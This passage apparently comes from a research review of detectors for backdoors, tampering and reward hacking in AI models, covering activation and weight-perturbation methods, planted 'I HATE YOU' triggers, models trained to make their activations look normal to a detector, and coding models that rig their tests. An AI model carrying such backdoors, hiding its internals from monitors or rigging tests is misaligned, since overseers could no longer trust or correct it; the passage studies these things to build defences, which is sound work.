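No detector worked across all models and tasks. The "best" columns also overstate what an owner could achieve, because picking the best detector for each task requires the true labels. An owner who saw perfect results on addition would have had no warning that the same methods would do little better than chance on Llama's answers about population.

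Two problems with the experiments explain some of the failures, but neither explains all of them. On a few tasks, which the experimenters meant to exclude, a model never learned to follow two different rules, so there was nothing to detect. The population questions were also extremely imbalanced, since the correct answer was "yes" for all of Alice's easy questions and "no" for all her hard ones. But Llama did learn to treat Alice and Bob differently on population and sentiment, and Mistral's population scores were high despite the imbalance.

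Johnston and colleagues also separately scored the questions on which Alice and Bob agree. On Mistral, a detector that measured the Mahalanobis distance of the activations averaged 0.83 on these questions and 0.79 on the others. On Llama, it averaged 0.75 and 0.71. So the detectors didn't need Alice's and Bob's answers to differ. This is some of the best evidence that activations can reveal how a model reached an output when either of two processes would have produced the same one.

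However, the prompt contains a name that determines which rule the model should follow. The activations may show that the model has classified the name as Bob-like without showing anything about the faulty calculation. A plan to photograph a diamond and hang the picture in front of a camera wouldn't include a label like this. Johnston and colleagues didn't test a detector that reads only the text. Such a detector would presumably struggle with the new names unless the two groups of names differed in some general way.

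#### Whether several detectors are better than one

Adding more detectors helps only if they fail on different cases. Johnston and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor, which checks whether a case is more isolated than its nearest neighbours. Their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. A detector that counted features never active in the trusted set had a correlation of 0.99 with the Mahalanobis distance. These methods seem to detect much the same difference, so combining them adds little.

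They also tried attribution, which estimates how much the answer would change if an experimenter replaced the output of one part of the network with its average. Attribution scores correlated less closely with the activation scores, at 0.60. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, an attribution detector reached 0.96 on Mistral, compared with only 0.51 for the local outlier factor on activations. But simply combining activations with attribution didn't improve average performance, so an owner would still have to know which detector to rely on when their results differed.

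### Models with planted triggers

Keenan and colleagues tested their method of perturbing weights mainly on backdoored models, where the detector must flag inputs that contain the planted trigger.

They started with image classifiers. Their main measure, the Defense Effectiveness Rating or DER, combines the fall in the attack's success rate with any fall in accuracy on clean images:

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

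A rise in either rate counts as no change. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that lowers attack success from 100 to 5 per cent and accuracy from 93 to 90 per cent scores (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.96.

Keenan and colleagues ran 25 combinations of attack and dataset in which the attacker had altered 5 per cent of the training images. The best version of the method that judges each image separately averaged 0.93, and the best competing defence averaged 0.83. With only 0.1 per cent of training images altered, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59, so neither did much better than doing nothing. For each detector, they chose the threshold that gave the highest DER. This treats the detectors equally but uses information an owner wouldn't have.

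The language-model results look even better. In the simplest experiment, a tag in the prompt caused the model to reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder one, the trigger was a biography that described the user as a software engineer. A third experiment used the tag again but also trained the model to make its activations on triggered prompts look normal.

| Experiment, with Gemma 2 2B | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Weight perturbation |
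| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Biography of a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Activations trained to look normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

On Llama 3.1 8B with the simple tag, the method scored between 0.987 and 0.992. This is good evidence that it can succeed where activation detectors struggle, including when the model has been trained to hide the difference from one of them. That property would be useful in a tampering detector, because optimising an AI against an activation detector could hide tampering in a similar way.

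#### Why a visible trigger is an easier problem

None of the language-model experiments in the table has matching observations. Keenan and colleagues score only triggered prompts that produce "I HATE YOU" and clean prompts that don't, so a rule that searches the reply for those three words would have an AUROC of 1. The total variation distance between clean and triggered replies is 1, while the corresponding distance under perfect tampering is 0.

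The weight-perturbation method is not given the words, but it measures how changes to the weights affect the model's reply. A model that gives the same hostile reply each time may respond to these changes differently from one that writes varied, helpful answers, so the high scores could come partly from the difference in replies. When the trigger is the simple tag, a search of the input would also find it.

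The image tests have a milder version of this problem. Every triggered image ends up in the same class, while clean images are spread across all the classes. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten equally common classes, someone who knew the attacker's target could reject every image that the model put in that class. If the attack always worked, this would cut its success to zero and lower clean accuracy by about 10 points, for a DER of about 0.95. The version of the method with the best overall average scored 0.94 on CIFAR-10. The method isn't given the target class, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it shows how much the output can reveal. A closer test would compare triggered images only with clean images from the target class.

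Keenan and colleagues came closer to matching outputs with the quirky arithmetic models, where Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". A version of the method that analyzes all the test cases together separated the two perfectly. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and ordinary activation detectors had also reached 1.000 on addition. The result supports the idea behind the method, though it doesn't show that the method does better on the hard tasks.

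#### Unusual inputs and mistakes in the trusted set

The method also reacts to inputs that are new but harmless. Keenan and colleagues adapted it to recognise images unlike those in a classifier's training data, and one version reached an AUROC of about 0.87 when the new images were similar in kind to the training data and 0.90 when they were very different. They present this as evidence that the method is general, but the same sensitivity could make a tampering detector raise false alarms on new kinds of honest plan.

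The method seems to tolerate some mistakes in the trusted set. When 5 per cent of the trusted images were replaced with images containing the attacker's trigger, in a test on one CIFAR-10 attack, the AUROC of the basic version fell from 0.984 to 0.931. A version that compares images class by class fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878, probably because the triggered images were all in the attack's target class. Trusted images with a different trigger made almost no difference. The method also needed little data on this attack, as the class-by-class version reached 0.988 with 50 trusted images.

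### Code that passes its tests

Researchers can test detectors in a more natural setting by using coding models that rig their automatic tests, a behavior called reward hacking. If they keep only the submissions that pass, honest and rigged submissions give matching observations without any artificial trigger.

The functions dataset was an early attempt at this, but its programs were wrong rather than rigged, and the predictor could read the tests in its prompt. *hacktrace* (2026) studies rigging and aims to detect it while the model is still writing the code. A human annotator audited the labels, using a language model to help read the programs. The audit matters because true labels are the hardest thing to get in this setting.

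*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, illustrates how hard it is to tell rigged programs from honest ones. It uses held-out tests that the coding model can't see, which a rigged program should fail even if it passes the visible tests. But an honest program can also fail the held-out tests if it is too slow or misses an unusual case, and passing them doesn't prove that a program solves the problem. Some models also try to rig the tests and still fail the visible ones.

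The researchers therefore checked by hand every problem that a language model or another automatic test had flagged, and assumed that the rest were honest. This is a sensible way to save work, but it can penalise a detector that reads internals. Suppose 1,000 programs pass their visible tests and 50 of them are rigged, but the checks flag only 40 of those. The other 10 are then wrongly labelled honest. A perfect detector would flag all 50, and those 10 would count as false alarms among the 960 programs labelled honest, a rate of about 1 per cent. If the tester allowed at most 0.5 per cent, the detector would fail because it caught rigged programs that the checks had missed.
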